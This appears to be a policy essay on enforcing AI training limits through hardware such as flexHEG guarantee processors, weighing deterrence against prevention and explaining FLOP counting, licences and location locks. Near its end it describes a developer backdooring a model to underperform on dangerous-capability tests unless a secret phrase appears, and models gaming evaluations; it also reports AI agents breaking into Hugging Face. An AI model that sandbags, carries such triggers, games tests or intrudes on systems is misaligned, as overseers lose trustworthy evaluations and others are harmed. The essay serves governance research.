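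Compulsory precautions reduce the problem. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken the required care owes nothing even if an accident happens. If the programme cost $95 million, a company that had to pay for every accident would refuse it, since it would save only $90 million. Under a negligence rule the company would buy it, since doing so would remove its whole expected liability of $100 million. If the programme cost $200 million, the company would refuse it even under a negligence rule. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem either. A company that insured itself for the full $1 trillion would be paying mostly to cover losses it would never have borne, and Shavell shows that companies with few enough assets will rationally buy no cover.

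Punishing a dangerous act can deter people with far fewer assets than punishing only the harm it causes. In one of Shavell's examples, a person gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only harm, the threat deters him only if he has at least 500 in assets, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50, which equals his gain. If the law punishes the act every time, assets of 50 are enough. This is a strong reason to penalise an unevaluated training run when it happens instead of waiting to see what the model does.

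Prevention can cost less or more than monitoring and punishment. Fencing a reservoir costs less than hiring guards to catch polluters, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive. A chip that only had to add up operations would be like the fence, while one that had to judge the purpose of every computation would be closer to the officer in every car.

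Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) found that neither preventive regulation nor liability is necessarily better, and that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability fails because some people who cause harm are never sued or cannot pay in full.

The mootness argument is an extreme version of the problem of offenders who cannot pay. If the violation destroys the authorities, nobody can collect a fine even from a rich offender, so the largest feasible sanction is zero.

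### Deterrence when the authorities may not survive

Suppose a would-be violator stands to gain 3 from breaking a rule and has a 50% chance of being caught, which would bring a sanction of 10. In Becker's model, they obey the rule because the expected sanction of 5 exceeds the gain.

Now suppose that the violation also has a 60% chance of destroying the authorities' power to punish. Only the remaining 40% counts, and the condition for deterrence becomes

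p × (1 − d) × s > g

where d is the chance that the power to punish is lost. The expected sanction falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is less than the gain of 3, and deterrence fails.

The authorities could restore deterrence by raising the sanction above 15 or the chance of detection above 75%. But if d reached 70%, even certain detection would leave the expected sanction at 3, no more than the gain. If d were 100%, no sanction would help.

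This calculation leaves out the violator's own losses in a catastrophe. A catastrophe that destroyed the courts might well ruin the company and kill its directors too. If the directors put their own loss at 10, a 60% chance of catastrophe would give them an expected loss of 6, which together with the expected sanction of 2 easily outweighs the gain. If they instead thought a catastrophe very unlikely, they would also expect the courts to survive. With d at 1%, the expected sanction would be 4.95, and the threat would work almost as well as before.

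The possibility that the authorities will lose their power to punish weakens the incentive to comply mainly for a violator who expects this to happen and expects to benefit from it. A state trying to dominate its rivals could fit this description, but a commercial developer would need rather unusual beliefs to do so.

A better case for prevention against commercial developers is that deterrence never stops everyone. Some people overestimate their gain or think they are too clever for the inspectors. Society tolerates the thefts that deterrence fails to prevent because it can absorb them. Suppose 20 companies could train a dangerous model and each has a 2% chance of breaking the rule in a given year. The chance of at least one violation is then 33% in the first year and 98% over ten years. If one violation in 100 led to catastrophe, the chance of one within the decade would be about 4%. Chips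 that stopped nine violations out of ten would reduce it to about 0.4%.

These figures are invented, but they show that prevention could be valuable even if every company responded to penalties most of the time. They also show that imperfect chips could be worth having.

### Offenders beyond deterrence

Even if the authorities survive, the terrorists and powerful states that Petrie and colleagues have in mind would be hard to deter.

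Terrorists are unlikely to break a limit on very large training runs. At the value recorded for Megaspeed's imports in November 2025, 10,000 chips would cost about $450 million, not including a building or electricity. A terrorist group is more likely to misuse a model that somebody else has trained. Against malicious use, Petrie and colleagues accordingly suggest location checks, which would make it harder to divert chips, and controlled deployment, in which a model would run only on approved devices that kept its safeguards in place and prevented anyone from copying it off them.

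Even with these measures, Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could probably get small amounts of computing power outside the system. They think this is tolerable because the most serious risks are likely to come from the most powerful models, which need far more computing power. But if deterrence failed to stop an attack that needs only a few ordinary chips, on-chip enforcement would not stop it either.

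Powerful states fit the argument better. They can afford the chips and ignore a foreign court, and some may believe that a lead in AI would be worth almost any economic sanction. In Becker's terms, s is small and g is very large. But a state that can resist punishment may also have the engineers to defeat a chip's defences or the factories to make chips without them. Whether prevention outperforms deterrence here depends on whether the state is better at resisting punishment or at getting around the hardware controls.

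Penalties also cannot deter people who don't know that they are breaking a rule or creating a danger. Petrie and colleagues had such accidents in mind when they wrote of unintended consequences. A chip that enforced the rule would stop these people as well as those who break it knowingly. But Shavell's remedy for ignorance, which is to inform people, is cheaper. A regulator could require chip sellers and cloud companies to pass on the rule to every customer big enough to break it.

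### Keeping options open

Irreversibility also matters when no one escapes punishment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop land when development would be permanent and the value of preserving the land was uncertain. They showed that if better information will arrive later, developing now has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to use that information. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). A planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too readily. Neither result requires the planner to dislike risk.

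The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing between finishing a training run now and waiting for a safety test. Suppose the model is worth 10 if it is harmless, but has a 5% chance of being dangerous and causing irreversible harm of 100. Finishing the run now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. A developer who compared this only with never finishing the run, which is worth zero, would go ahead.

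But suppose that waiting lowers the value of a harmless model by 2, to 8, and that the test reliably shows whether the model is dangerous. The developer can then abandon the model if it is dangerous and finish it if it is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, clearly more than training now. If someone could instead undo the harm for 5 once it appeared, training now would be worth 9.25 and would be the better choice.

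The advantage of waiting depends on how good the test is. If it missed half of the dangerous models, waiting would be worth 5.1, only slightly more than going ahead. If it also wrongly rejected one harmless model in five, the value would drop to about 3.6, and the developer should not wait. Current tests are far from reliable. Petrie and colleagues say that making evaluations robust is a very difficult open problem when a developer may have trained the model to underperform on them.

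Arrow, Fisher and Henry's results therefore support a rule that requires evaluation before a developer proceeds, provided the evaluation is informative. They do not favour enforcing that rule through hardware rather than punishment, because a developer that waits for fear of prison keeps its options open just as well as one whose chips have stopped running.

Option value does give a reason to develop the hardware early. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought that AI was not yet powerful enough to require strong international governance. But they also thought that this could change within a few years, and that developing the hardware would probably take several. Because the guarantee processor would be programmable, governments could install it first and decide on the rules later. If a government waited until it was sure of the danger, the chips already in its data centres would not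 be able to enforce any rules.

Prevention can also do irreversible harm. If a blocked run would have led to a medical treatment, reversing the decision later will not help patients who died during the delay. Governments may also find it hard to give up the power to restrict every advanced chip once they have it. Both possibilities reduce the value of installing the mechanism early, so the argument from option value does not always favour more restriction.

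### Whether detection can come in time

Monitoring doesn't have to end in punishment. If officials discover a forbidden run while it is still going, they can order the data centre to stop it, or have the electricity cut off. This prevents the harm as effectively as a chip would, as long as

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

A 10^26 FLOP run would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips. If officials needed three weeks to notice it, two weeks to obtain a court order and a day to cut the power, they would stop it more than two months before it finished. On 100,000 chips the same run would take about 12 days, and they would cut the power about three weeks after it ended. Faster chips shorten the time further, so a monitoring system that is fast enough one year may be too slow a few years later.

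The deadline for officials to intervene can fall before or after the end of the training run. If the danger came from releasing the finished model, they would also have the weeks between training and release. If the system could do serious damage during training, they would have less time than the full run. If anyone copied the weights to another country or published them, closing the original data centre would achieve little.

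An incident from July 2026 gives some idea of how long detection can take. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation.

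Attribution came a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face may have noticed the intrusion before disclosing it, so the dates don't show exactly how long detection took. But a response that depended on knowing who was responsible could not have prevented any damage that became permanent during those first three days. OpenAI could examine its own systems, which an outside regulator might not be able to do if a company didn't cooperate. On the other hand, a nine-day delay between the start of an attack and attribution would leave plenty of time to stop a four-month training run.

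Prosecution is much slower than an emergency order. In the Supermicro case, charges took ten months. When harm cannot be undone, a fast emergency order therefore matters far more than a fast trial.

### Punishing the preparations

The law can also punish people before they do any harm. It punishes attempted murder even when the victim is unhurt, and it often punishes people for carrying concealed weapons. Shavell's explanation is that punishing only successful crimes would deter too few people from serious crimes if the police often fail to identify offenders and the offenders have little money to lose. He also notes that one act can be a sign that another may follow, so the police may prevent a shooting by responding when someone brandishes a gun.

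Before a large training run, the developer has to acquire and install thousands of chips and secure a large supply of electricity. A law could require the owner to register the chips and the data centre, and to report a planned run before starting it. Failing to do either would be an offence that the authorities could prosecute before a dangerous model existed. The authorisation requirement in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would work partly this way.

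Punishing early also repairs the deterrence calculation. In the example with a sanction of 10 and a gain of 3, the violator had a 50% chance of being caught, but a 60% chance that the harm would destroy the power to punish. That calculation assumed that the authorities would catch the violator only after the harm. Suppose instead that they have a 30% chance of catching it beforehand and a 20% chance of catching it afterwards. The expected sanction is then

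0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.8

This exceeds the gain, so the would-be violator obeys the rule. With the overall chance of detection still at 50%, a chance of more than one in six of being caught beforehand is enough to deter them, even if most detections come too late.

Penalties for earlier acts will not deter a state that can ignore them or a person who does not fear prison. Earlier acts are also more ambiguous, because a company that buys 10,000 chips may intend to run a legal service. The earlier the law intervenes, the more innocent people face questioning or paperwork.

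Aarne and Petrie's plan for on-chip enforcement includes much of the same apparatus. They propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, partly to stop anyone from stockpiling chips that lack the enforcement mechanism. A government that built this registry would already have much of what it needs to find large runs early. The chips would also stop runs that the registry and the inspectors had missed.

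### When only prevention will do

For prevention in hardware to be the only adequate way to enforce a rule, four things have to be true.

- A single violation could cause irreversible harm so great that society cannot accept even an occasional failure.
- Penalties would leave a substantial risk of violation, because some capable violators do not fear them, can resist them, cannot pay enough, or expect the authorities to lose their power.
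- Officials could not reliably discover the violation or its preparations and stop it before the harm became irreversible.
- The violators would depend on chips that could recognise the forbidden computation and block it, and could not easily defeat the mechanism.

Supporters of flexHEG emphasise the first condition, but it doesn't establish the others. A slow training run in a registered data centre might meet the first condition but not the third, because inspectors would have months to find it. A terrorist using a few ordinary chips might meet the first three but not the last.

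The conditions are most likely to all hold for a state, or a company under a state's protection, that has enough restricted chips to finish a dangerous run within days but lacks the means to tamper with them. This is a real possibility, but much narrower than "AI could cause irreversible harm". It would broaden if chips became faster and inspections did not, or if developers learned to produce dangerous models with much less computation. The drop in computation would also make it harder to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work on a chip.

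Even when all four conditions hold, prevention has to be worth its cost. Its benefit is the reduction in whatever risk remains after monitoring and penalties. Suppose that the remaining risk is a 0.1% chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and that the chips would prevent 80% of such catastrophes. The chips would then be worth about $8 billion a year. If making them, running the system and wrongly blocking lawful work cost more than that, governments should improve their monitoring instead. If the remaining risk were 0.01%, the break-even cost would be $800 million a year.

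Nobody has measured this risk, and the calculation is even less stable for human extinction. Anyone who values humanity's survival highly enough can use a tiny probability of extinction to justify almost any restriction. But the same value would also justify spending enormous sums on inspectors, so the choice between inspectors and restrictions built into chips depends on how much additional risk each would remove.

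The harm from blocking chips by mistake depends heavily on the rule. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would interrupt only the few developers who trained the largest models. A developer stopped by mistake would lose days or weeks, but it could save the weights and continue once somebody corrected the error. A temporary loss is worth accepting to avoid a permanent one. The case for blocking is weaker for chips that run finished models, because a hospital or a power company might depend on them when they stopped.

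## How a chip checks a computation and blocks it

Prevention in hardware only works if a chip can recognise a forbidden computation and stop it. In the flexHEG design, a small "guarantee processor" does this by reading the data that enters and leaves the AI chip and cutting off the flow if necessary. The processor and the AI chip both sit inside the tamper-proof enclosure.

Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. Together they perform

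100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

and reach 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The rule is again that no model may pass 10^26 FLOP without a signed record that it has passed a safety evaluation.

By day 29, each chip has performed only 10^21 FLOP, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips do in almost any job. The traffic between the chips shows that they are training a single model. In a common arrangement, each chip works on its own share of the training data and calculates how the weights should change (the gradients). The chips then average their gradients, update the weights and start the next step. A processor that can read this traffic can identify which chips have contributed to the model.

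### Forming the cluster

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a protocol in which a job begins with a declaration of which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and obtains the public keys of the chips on its list. It can get them from a table stored on the device or from an outside authority, which then learns the cluster's size before training starts. The processor next generates a secret key for its outgoing data and sends each approved recipient a copy that only that recipient can decrypt. After that, it encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure.

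A chip that is not on the list cannot join the job because it has no key to read the data. Each processor can also check that incoming data came from another guarantee processor and that nobody altered it on the way. Because a chip often sends the same data to many chips at once, it uses the same key for all its recipients. This is a weakness, since an attacker who broke into one device could use the keys stored there to read or forge messages from every chip that sends data to it.

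### Counting the operations

Each guarantee processor needs an accurate count of its own chip's FLOP. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined owner, because firmware can access them and they were built for debugging. The processor could instead read the instructions sent to the chip, or estimate the work from the chip's electricity use. If it measured only time and assumed that the chip always ran at full speed, the count would reach 10^26 FLOP after 12 days, when the real total was only 4 × 10^25.

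A stricter method requires the developer's software to declare each calculation, such as the multiplication of two tables, as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor then repeats a random sample and compares the results. *Technical Options* suggests giving this processor about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, enough to recheck the work of one of that chip's 192 computing units. If it rechecked one calculation in 192, a developer who falsified 1,000 calculations would escape notice only about 0.5% of the time. A chip might perform that many in under two minutes, so a developer who kept falsifying the record would probably be caught quickly. Sampling tests only declared calculations, so undeclared work would have to be detected another way, for example from the power readings.

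The processors then have to combine their counts. A single running total would not work, because chips pass results back and forth and would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and returns a result labeled "3,000". If A adds this to its 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 in total.

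To avoid this, each chip keeps a log with a separate line for every chip that has contributed, and attaches the log to all the data it sends. When a chip receives data, it adds lines for any chips missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher figure. Chip A's log would then show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000.

Each line takes about 28 bytes, so a log for 100,000 chips would take about 3 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange. The log leaves out work whose results have not yet arrived, but that work can't have influenced the local copy of the model.

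A chip could still do uncounted computation while it sends a message. The log goes out at the start of the message, so the chip could add later results at the end. *Technical Options* proposes that the sender add a margin to its count in advance. If the chip used up the margin before the message ended, the guarantee processor would cut the message off.

### Stopping the run

As the total approaches 10^26, each processor checks for the signed evaluation record. If there is no valid record, the processor blocks any operation that would take the model over the limit. Petrie and colleagues include operations that merge earlier results, since two results below the limit can exceed it together. The evaluation could also run on flexHEG chips, which could certify that the developer had tested these particular weights, without revealing them.

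The processor can enforce this if it controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The processor can then hold back new instructions, or leave the other chips' gradients encrypted so that the chip can't complete the next update. The other processors apply the same rule to nearly the same total, so the whole run stops without an order from a central authority. The developer keeps the saved weights and can continue once the model has passed its evaluation.

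*flexHEG*, a talk on the design (Dalrymple, 2025), described another way to check a rule across a cluster. The processors would examine the plan for the whole computation before it began, and each would then make sure its own chip carried out its part of the plan. They would block any code they had not checked and approved. On the first day, this method would catch a run planned to use 10^27 FLOP, while counting FLOP would catch it only after the developer had paid for 29 days of computing.

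But a fixed plan cannot describe every modern model. Many are "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of input to only a few parts of the network and choose those parts while running. For such models, the processors would have to record what the chips actually did.

### When one run becomes several jobs

Large training runs rarely finish without interruption. *Technical Options* cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop more than 50 times a day. After each interruption, the developer resumes from the latest saved weights. If the count reset to zero with every new job, an ordinary run would never reach the limit. A developer could also evade the rule by stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, saving the weights and loading them into a supposedly new project.

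The count therefore has to be kept with the weights. When the chips save a model, the guarantee processors sign a certificate that contains the log. Any later job that loads the weights also loads the certificate and starts counting from its totals. Because the log lists each chip's work separately, a developer can combine two versions of a model without double-counting the work they share.

A dishonest developer might throw away the certificate and feed in the weights as if they were training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the data, confirm that people had produced it and sign its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Or the chips could accept only data whose hash somebody had recorded months earlier, for example on a public blockchain. *Technical Options* calculates that with a three-month delay, a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP at a time would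 need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

A developer who wanted only 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to wait once, for three months. The delay would also stop honest developers from training on recent data unless an auditor had approved it. Auditing is more work, but it could block the evasion instead of slowing it down.

Some work could still go uncounted. Developers often use one model to generate training answers for another and keep only the best. If some chips produce only rejected answers and never send them on, their work does not enter the log. Someone could also move the weights to ordinary chips, which don't count computation, so Petrie and colleagues suggest a rule that models above a certain size may never be sent to a device without flexHEG. The chips would encrypt such a model so that only approved flexHEG devices could open it.

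### Interlock, network card or firmware

A manufacturer could put the guarantee processor on a server's network card instead of inside the AI chip, or write firmware that lets a processor already on the chip perform the same functions.

| Version | What it can read | How it blocks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock inside or beside the AI chip | All data and instructions entering and leaving the chip | Holds back data and instructions | Needs the chip maker's help and years of design work |
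| Network card | Traffic between racks and, less reliably, the chip's memory | Cuts a rack off from the rest of the cluster | Misses traffic on direct links between chips |
| Firmware on the AI chip | The chip's internal state | Stops or slows the chip | Depends on the chip's existing physical security |

An interlock built into the chip gives the most reliable view, and its signals would be hard for an attacker to reach. But it is the slowest to introduce. *Technical Options* estimates that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

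A network card would be quicker to fit, and the chip maker would not have to produce it. Amazon already puts its own cards in servers built around Nvidia chips. But Nvidia's NVL72 racks join 72 chips through NVLink, a fast direct connection, so traffic within a rack never reaches the network card. A card that controlled the traffic between racks would still be enough to enforce the 10^26 rule, because 72 of the chips in the example would need about 110 years to reach the limit on their own. A rule about small computations would need something closer to the chip.

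The card could also read the chip's memory directly, but those readings would pass through several other components, where a sophisticated owner might falsify them.

A firmware update could add these checks to chips already in data centres. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for management and security, one of which has access to everything on the chip. Nvidia would have to write or at least sign the new firmware, and outsiders would struggle to verify what it did because the chip is proprietary. An attacker with physical access to a poorly protected chip can also make it accept forged firmware by disturbing its voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature.

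Ordinary software could help prove what a chip had done, but it could not stop the chip from doing something else, because the owner can replace the software.

All these versions can slow the chips down. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's NVLink connections would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all the traffic between the chip and its main memory would take about 11%. Purpose-built circuits might reduce these overheads. The report's rough guess is that developers could tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in normal use and 5% where regulations required it. By that standard, developers seem able to tolerate an interlock on the network or NVLink connections, but not one that encrypts all memory traffic.

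### Operating licences

An operating licence needs much less information about the computation. Ansari describes a circuit design by Petrie in which the chip generates a random number and the owner sends it to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains the number. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. It also checks that the number matches, which stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Neither check requires an internet connection, so the owner can carry the licence to the chip on a memory stick.

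The licence gives the chip an allowance, which shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. A proposal from the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the 29-day run would take about eight years.

In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. However, the blocks are spread over the whole surface of the chip, with no single barrier around them.

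An allowance can be set in time or in computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that expire after a set amount of computing, which could limit a run without any communication between chips. If each of the 100,000 chips had an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, the cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in total before the owner had to return to the authority. But the chips would also stop if the owner had spent the allowance on 1,000 small, legal jobs, because they couldn't distinguish those jobs from one large run.

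A time limit requires the chip to have a clock that its owner cannot tamper with. The chip could instead count its own working cycles, but its owner could then leave it switched off and save the allowance for a forbidden run.

The licence also has to be shorter than the run it is meant to prevent. With a 30-day licence, the developer could finish the 29-day run before renewal. With a seven-day licence, the cluster could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP before the authority could refuse to renew it. To know that it should refuse, the authority must have learned of the run by then in some other way, because a licence check does not show what the chip is computing.

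For a licence that covers only runs above the limit, the guarantee processor would do the counting, and smaller jobs would never need one.

### Location locks

A location check times a chip's signed reply to a server's challenge. Since the message has to travel both ways,

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. The lower limit is safe only if the owner has no faster connection, such as a radio or laser link, so an authority that expects cheating should use 1,500 kilometres.

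The actual distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. An owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear closer than it is, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. To fake a closer location, the owner would have to extract the private key and put it in another device near the server.

The places a reply time can rule out depend on where the server is. A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, but the same reply to a server in Hanoi does not, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometres away. For a server in Hanoi to rule out China, the chip would have to answer in about one millisecond. With several servers, the authority can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of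 several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

For a location lock, the chip itself sends a challenge to a server, times the answer, and restricts its own operation if the answer comes too late. The chip needs a reliable clock, since an owner who could slow the clock could make a distant server seem close.

Dalrymple wants location checks to work even for a data centre that sends no data out. Satellites would broadcast signed signals, and the chips would receive them through a data diode, a one-way link. A smuggler might put the antenna in an approved country and relay the signals to chips elsewhere, so the chips would again need an accurate clock to detect the delay this adds.

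### Limits on cluster size

Chips could also enforce a limit on training without counting operations, by capping how many of them can exchange data with each other. With a cap of 1,000, a cluster of the chips in the example would take almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The manufacturer could assemble the chips into a fixed pod, where they communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Or each chip could check the identity of the chips it is connected to and apply a cap, which a regulator could raise for an approved developer. Fixed pods are simpler, but chips in large clusters often fail, and the owner would need a secure way to replace them. The adjustable cap avoids that problem, but attackers could target the instruction that raises it.

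One American proposal would have limited communication outside a pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. NVLink on an H100 can carry 900 gigabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes, which NVLink could send in under a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, the transfer would take more than 13 minutes, a delay that would cripple a training method that exchanges data at every step.

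Newer training methods exchange data less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker would need to tamper with only a few chips, which could then carry the averaged gradients between clusters. Cluster limits are therefore becoming less useful as a substitute for counting, and Ansari rates the on-chip versions as speculative. Licences and location locks would be less affected, because they do not depend on how the chips share their work.

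### Updating the rules

Limits such as 10^26 FLOP go out of date, and programmers make mistakes, so the chips need a way to receive new rules. The authorised parties sign a new ruleset and publish it. The guarantee processor checks the signatures before installing the ruleset, and keeps its version number in protected memory so that the owner cannot go back to an older version.

An owner might not want to install a stricter rule, so *Technical Options* combines updates with licences. Each new licence specifies the oldest ruleset allowed, and a chip with an older ruleset will not run. The owner can put off the update only until the current licence expires. With three-month licences, the cluster in the example could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

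Dalrymple suggested that rules should be updatable about every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. In ten minutes the cluster would perform only 0.024% of the limit. The chips could receive these updates through a data diode without any risk of leaking the owner's data.

All these mechanisms have to stop or at least restrict the chip when a check fails. Otherwise, the owner could evade a licence requirement by never requesting a licence, or a location check by unplugging the network cable. The chip cannot distinguish an accidental fault from a deliberate one, so it has to treat a missing response as a failed check.

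A broken server at the licensing authority could shut down data centres that have done nothing wrong. Early renewal gives some protection, since chips that hold 30-day licences and renew them every week can run for more than three weeks without contact. But a violator could also keep running for that long after the authority stops renewing its licences. A fallback ruleset that always permits small jobs would limit the damage from a failure, though it would have to be correct from the start, because an owner with a permanent right to use it cannot be forced to install a repair.

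### What exists in 2026

Many of the parts are already on sale. Besides signed firmware and attestation, the H100 has circuits that encrypt data passing between the chip and the rest of its server. Amazon's Nitro system uses network cards as a security barrier between customers. Intel On Demand lets Intel activate processor features through a licence, and RAND compared its own licensing proposal to it. None of these companies designed its product to stop a determined owner with physical access to the hardware from breaking a rule. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects and attests to work on its chips, did not cover jobs spread over several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

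Prototypes exist for some of the milder functions. *Technical Options* mentions a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. This can help identify a computation, but the device is not on the data path, so it cannot block the computation. Researchers have also used existing confidential computing to test a model while hiding its weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Location checks are further along than the other mechanisms. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals, offers money for a comprehensive prototype on Nvidia's leading chips.

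The more ambitious functions had no public prototypes when Ansari surveyed them in April 2026. Ansari also found no published work on how much a chip would slow down if all its data passed through a guarantee processor, so the encryption figures above remain estimates. The survey takes the more cautious view where sources disagree, and it covers only public work, so a company may have got further in private.

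The power-measuring device falls well short of a chip that can stop a training run. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced a round of grants for research to show that the design was feasible. An essay from IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into a product.

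*Technical Options* called for the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Its estimates imply that if chip makers began work on a built-in interlock in January 2027, chips without one would remain useful for training leading models until between late 2030 and late 2034. A network card or firmware update could be ready sooner, within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

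## Which rules a chip can decide and which it cannot

A guarantee processor can base a decision to block a computation only on the data and instructions passing through it and any signed messages it receives from outside. To enforce the rule against training past 10^26 FLOP without a signed evaluation record, it only has to add up the FLOP and check a signature. Enforcing a rule against using AI to commit crimes would require information that never reaches the chip.

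### Rules that come down to a measurement

Location and licence rules are the easiest for a chip to decide, because the answer doesn't depend on what the chip is computing. The chip checks its location by timing a reply and its licence by checking a signature, and both checks work equally well during a training run or a weather simulation.

Cluster size is harder for a chip to determine on its own. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a server's main processor can detect only its own connections, and that network cards and switches receive information only about directly attached devices. The guarantee processors therefore have to establish the cluster's size together before a job starts.

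Measuring total FLOP also requires chips to cooperate, but comparing the shared count with a limit is trivial. The difficulty is deciding which computation to count, because the limit applies to a model and developers have some freedom over where one model ends and another begins. Petrie and colleagues discuss systems that combine several neural networks, each handling certain kinds of input. If a developer trained ten such networks separately, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP for each, the combined system would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP. No chip would have recorded a violation, because the networks exchange too little data to show that they belong together.

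Splitting a system this way harms its performance, so Petrie and colleagues think size limits could still work if regulators set them low enough to account for splitting. They also suggest ordinary monitoring, with developers reporting basic facts about their training runs so that a regulator could look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

Ansari describes other ways around a training limit, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune an existing model (train it further for a particular purpose), enlarge it, or distil it (train a smaller model on its answers). A count that stays attached to the weights covers fine-tuning and enlargement, but it misses distillation if the larger model's answers enter the new run as ordinary data. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and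 a limit on training doesn't apply to this.

### Data and model design

Chips can count training data much as they count FLOP, and can check that every file comes from a dataset that auditors have approved. It is much harder to establish that other datasets contain nothing dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think that relatively simple detectors, small enough to run on the guarantee processor, might recognise some kinds of risky biological data. But a developer who knew about the detectors could try to disguise the data by encoding it differently. O'Gara and colleagues also note that in large runs only some of the chips may handle the input data. The rest receive half-processed numbers from other chips, so they would have to rely on certificates from the chips that had read the original data.

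The processors' records might also reveal a model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and some of the methods used to train it. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that the records could in principle show whether a developer had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They add that this might not be very useful by itself. Researchers don't yet know which architectures and training methods make a model dangerous, so nobody could write a good rule even if the chips could enforce it perfectly.

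One way to make a vague rule checkable by a chip is to replace it with a measurable requirement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers could be required to use a certain amount of computation to supervise each model they deploy. A chip could check the amount of computation but not the quality of the supervision. Aarne and Petrie think even this requirement might discourage competitors from saving money on safety.

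### Evaluations and models that underperform

A chip could enforce an evaluation rule by confirming that a particular set of weights received a particular score on a particular test, but this would not show whether the score reflects what the model can do.

Suppose the rule lets training continue only if a model scores below 20% on a test of its ability to help design biological weapons. A developer whose model would score 60% could train it to give wrong answers on that subject unless the question contained a secret phrase. The model would then score perhaps 15%. Every signature would be valid, the chips would let the run continue, and the developer could use the phrase to recover the ability later.

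The guarantee processors can keep the test questions secret, which stops a developer from training a model to fail those exact questions. But the developer can still train it to fail on the whole subject. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the hardware might verify that no such training took place, though they think this would be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets. Aarne and Petrie also consider the possibility that a model will try to game its evaluations without the developer's involvement.

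Tests of good behaviour have the opposite weakness. If the rule requires a high score for honesty, the developer has a reason to train the model to be honest only in situations that resemble the test.

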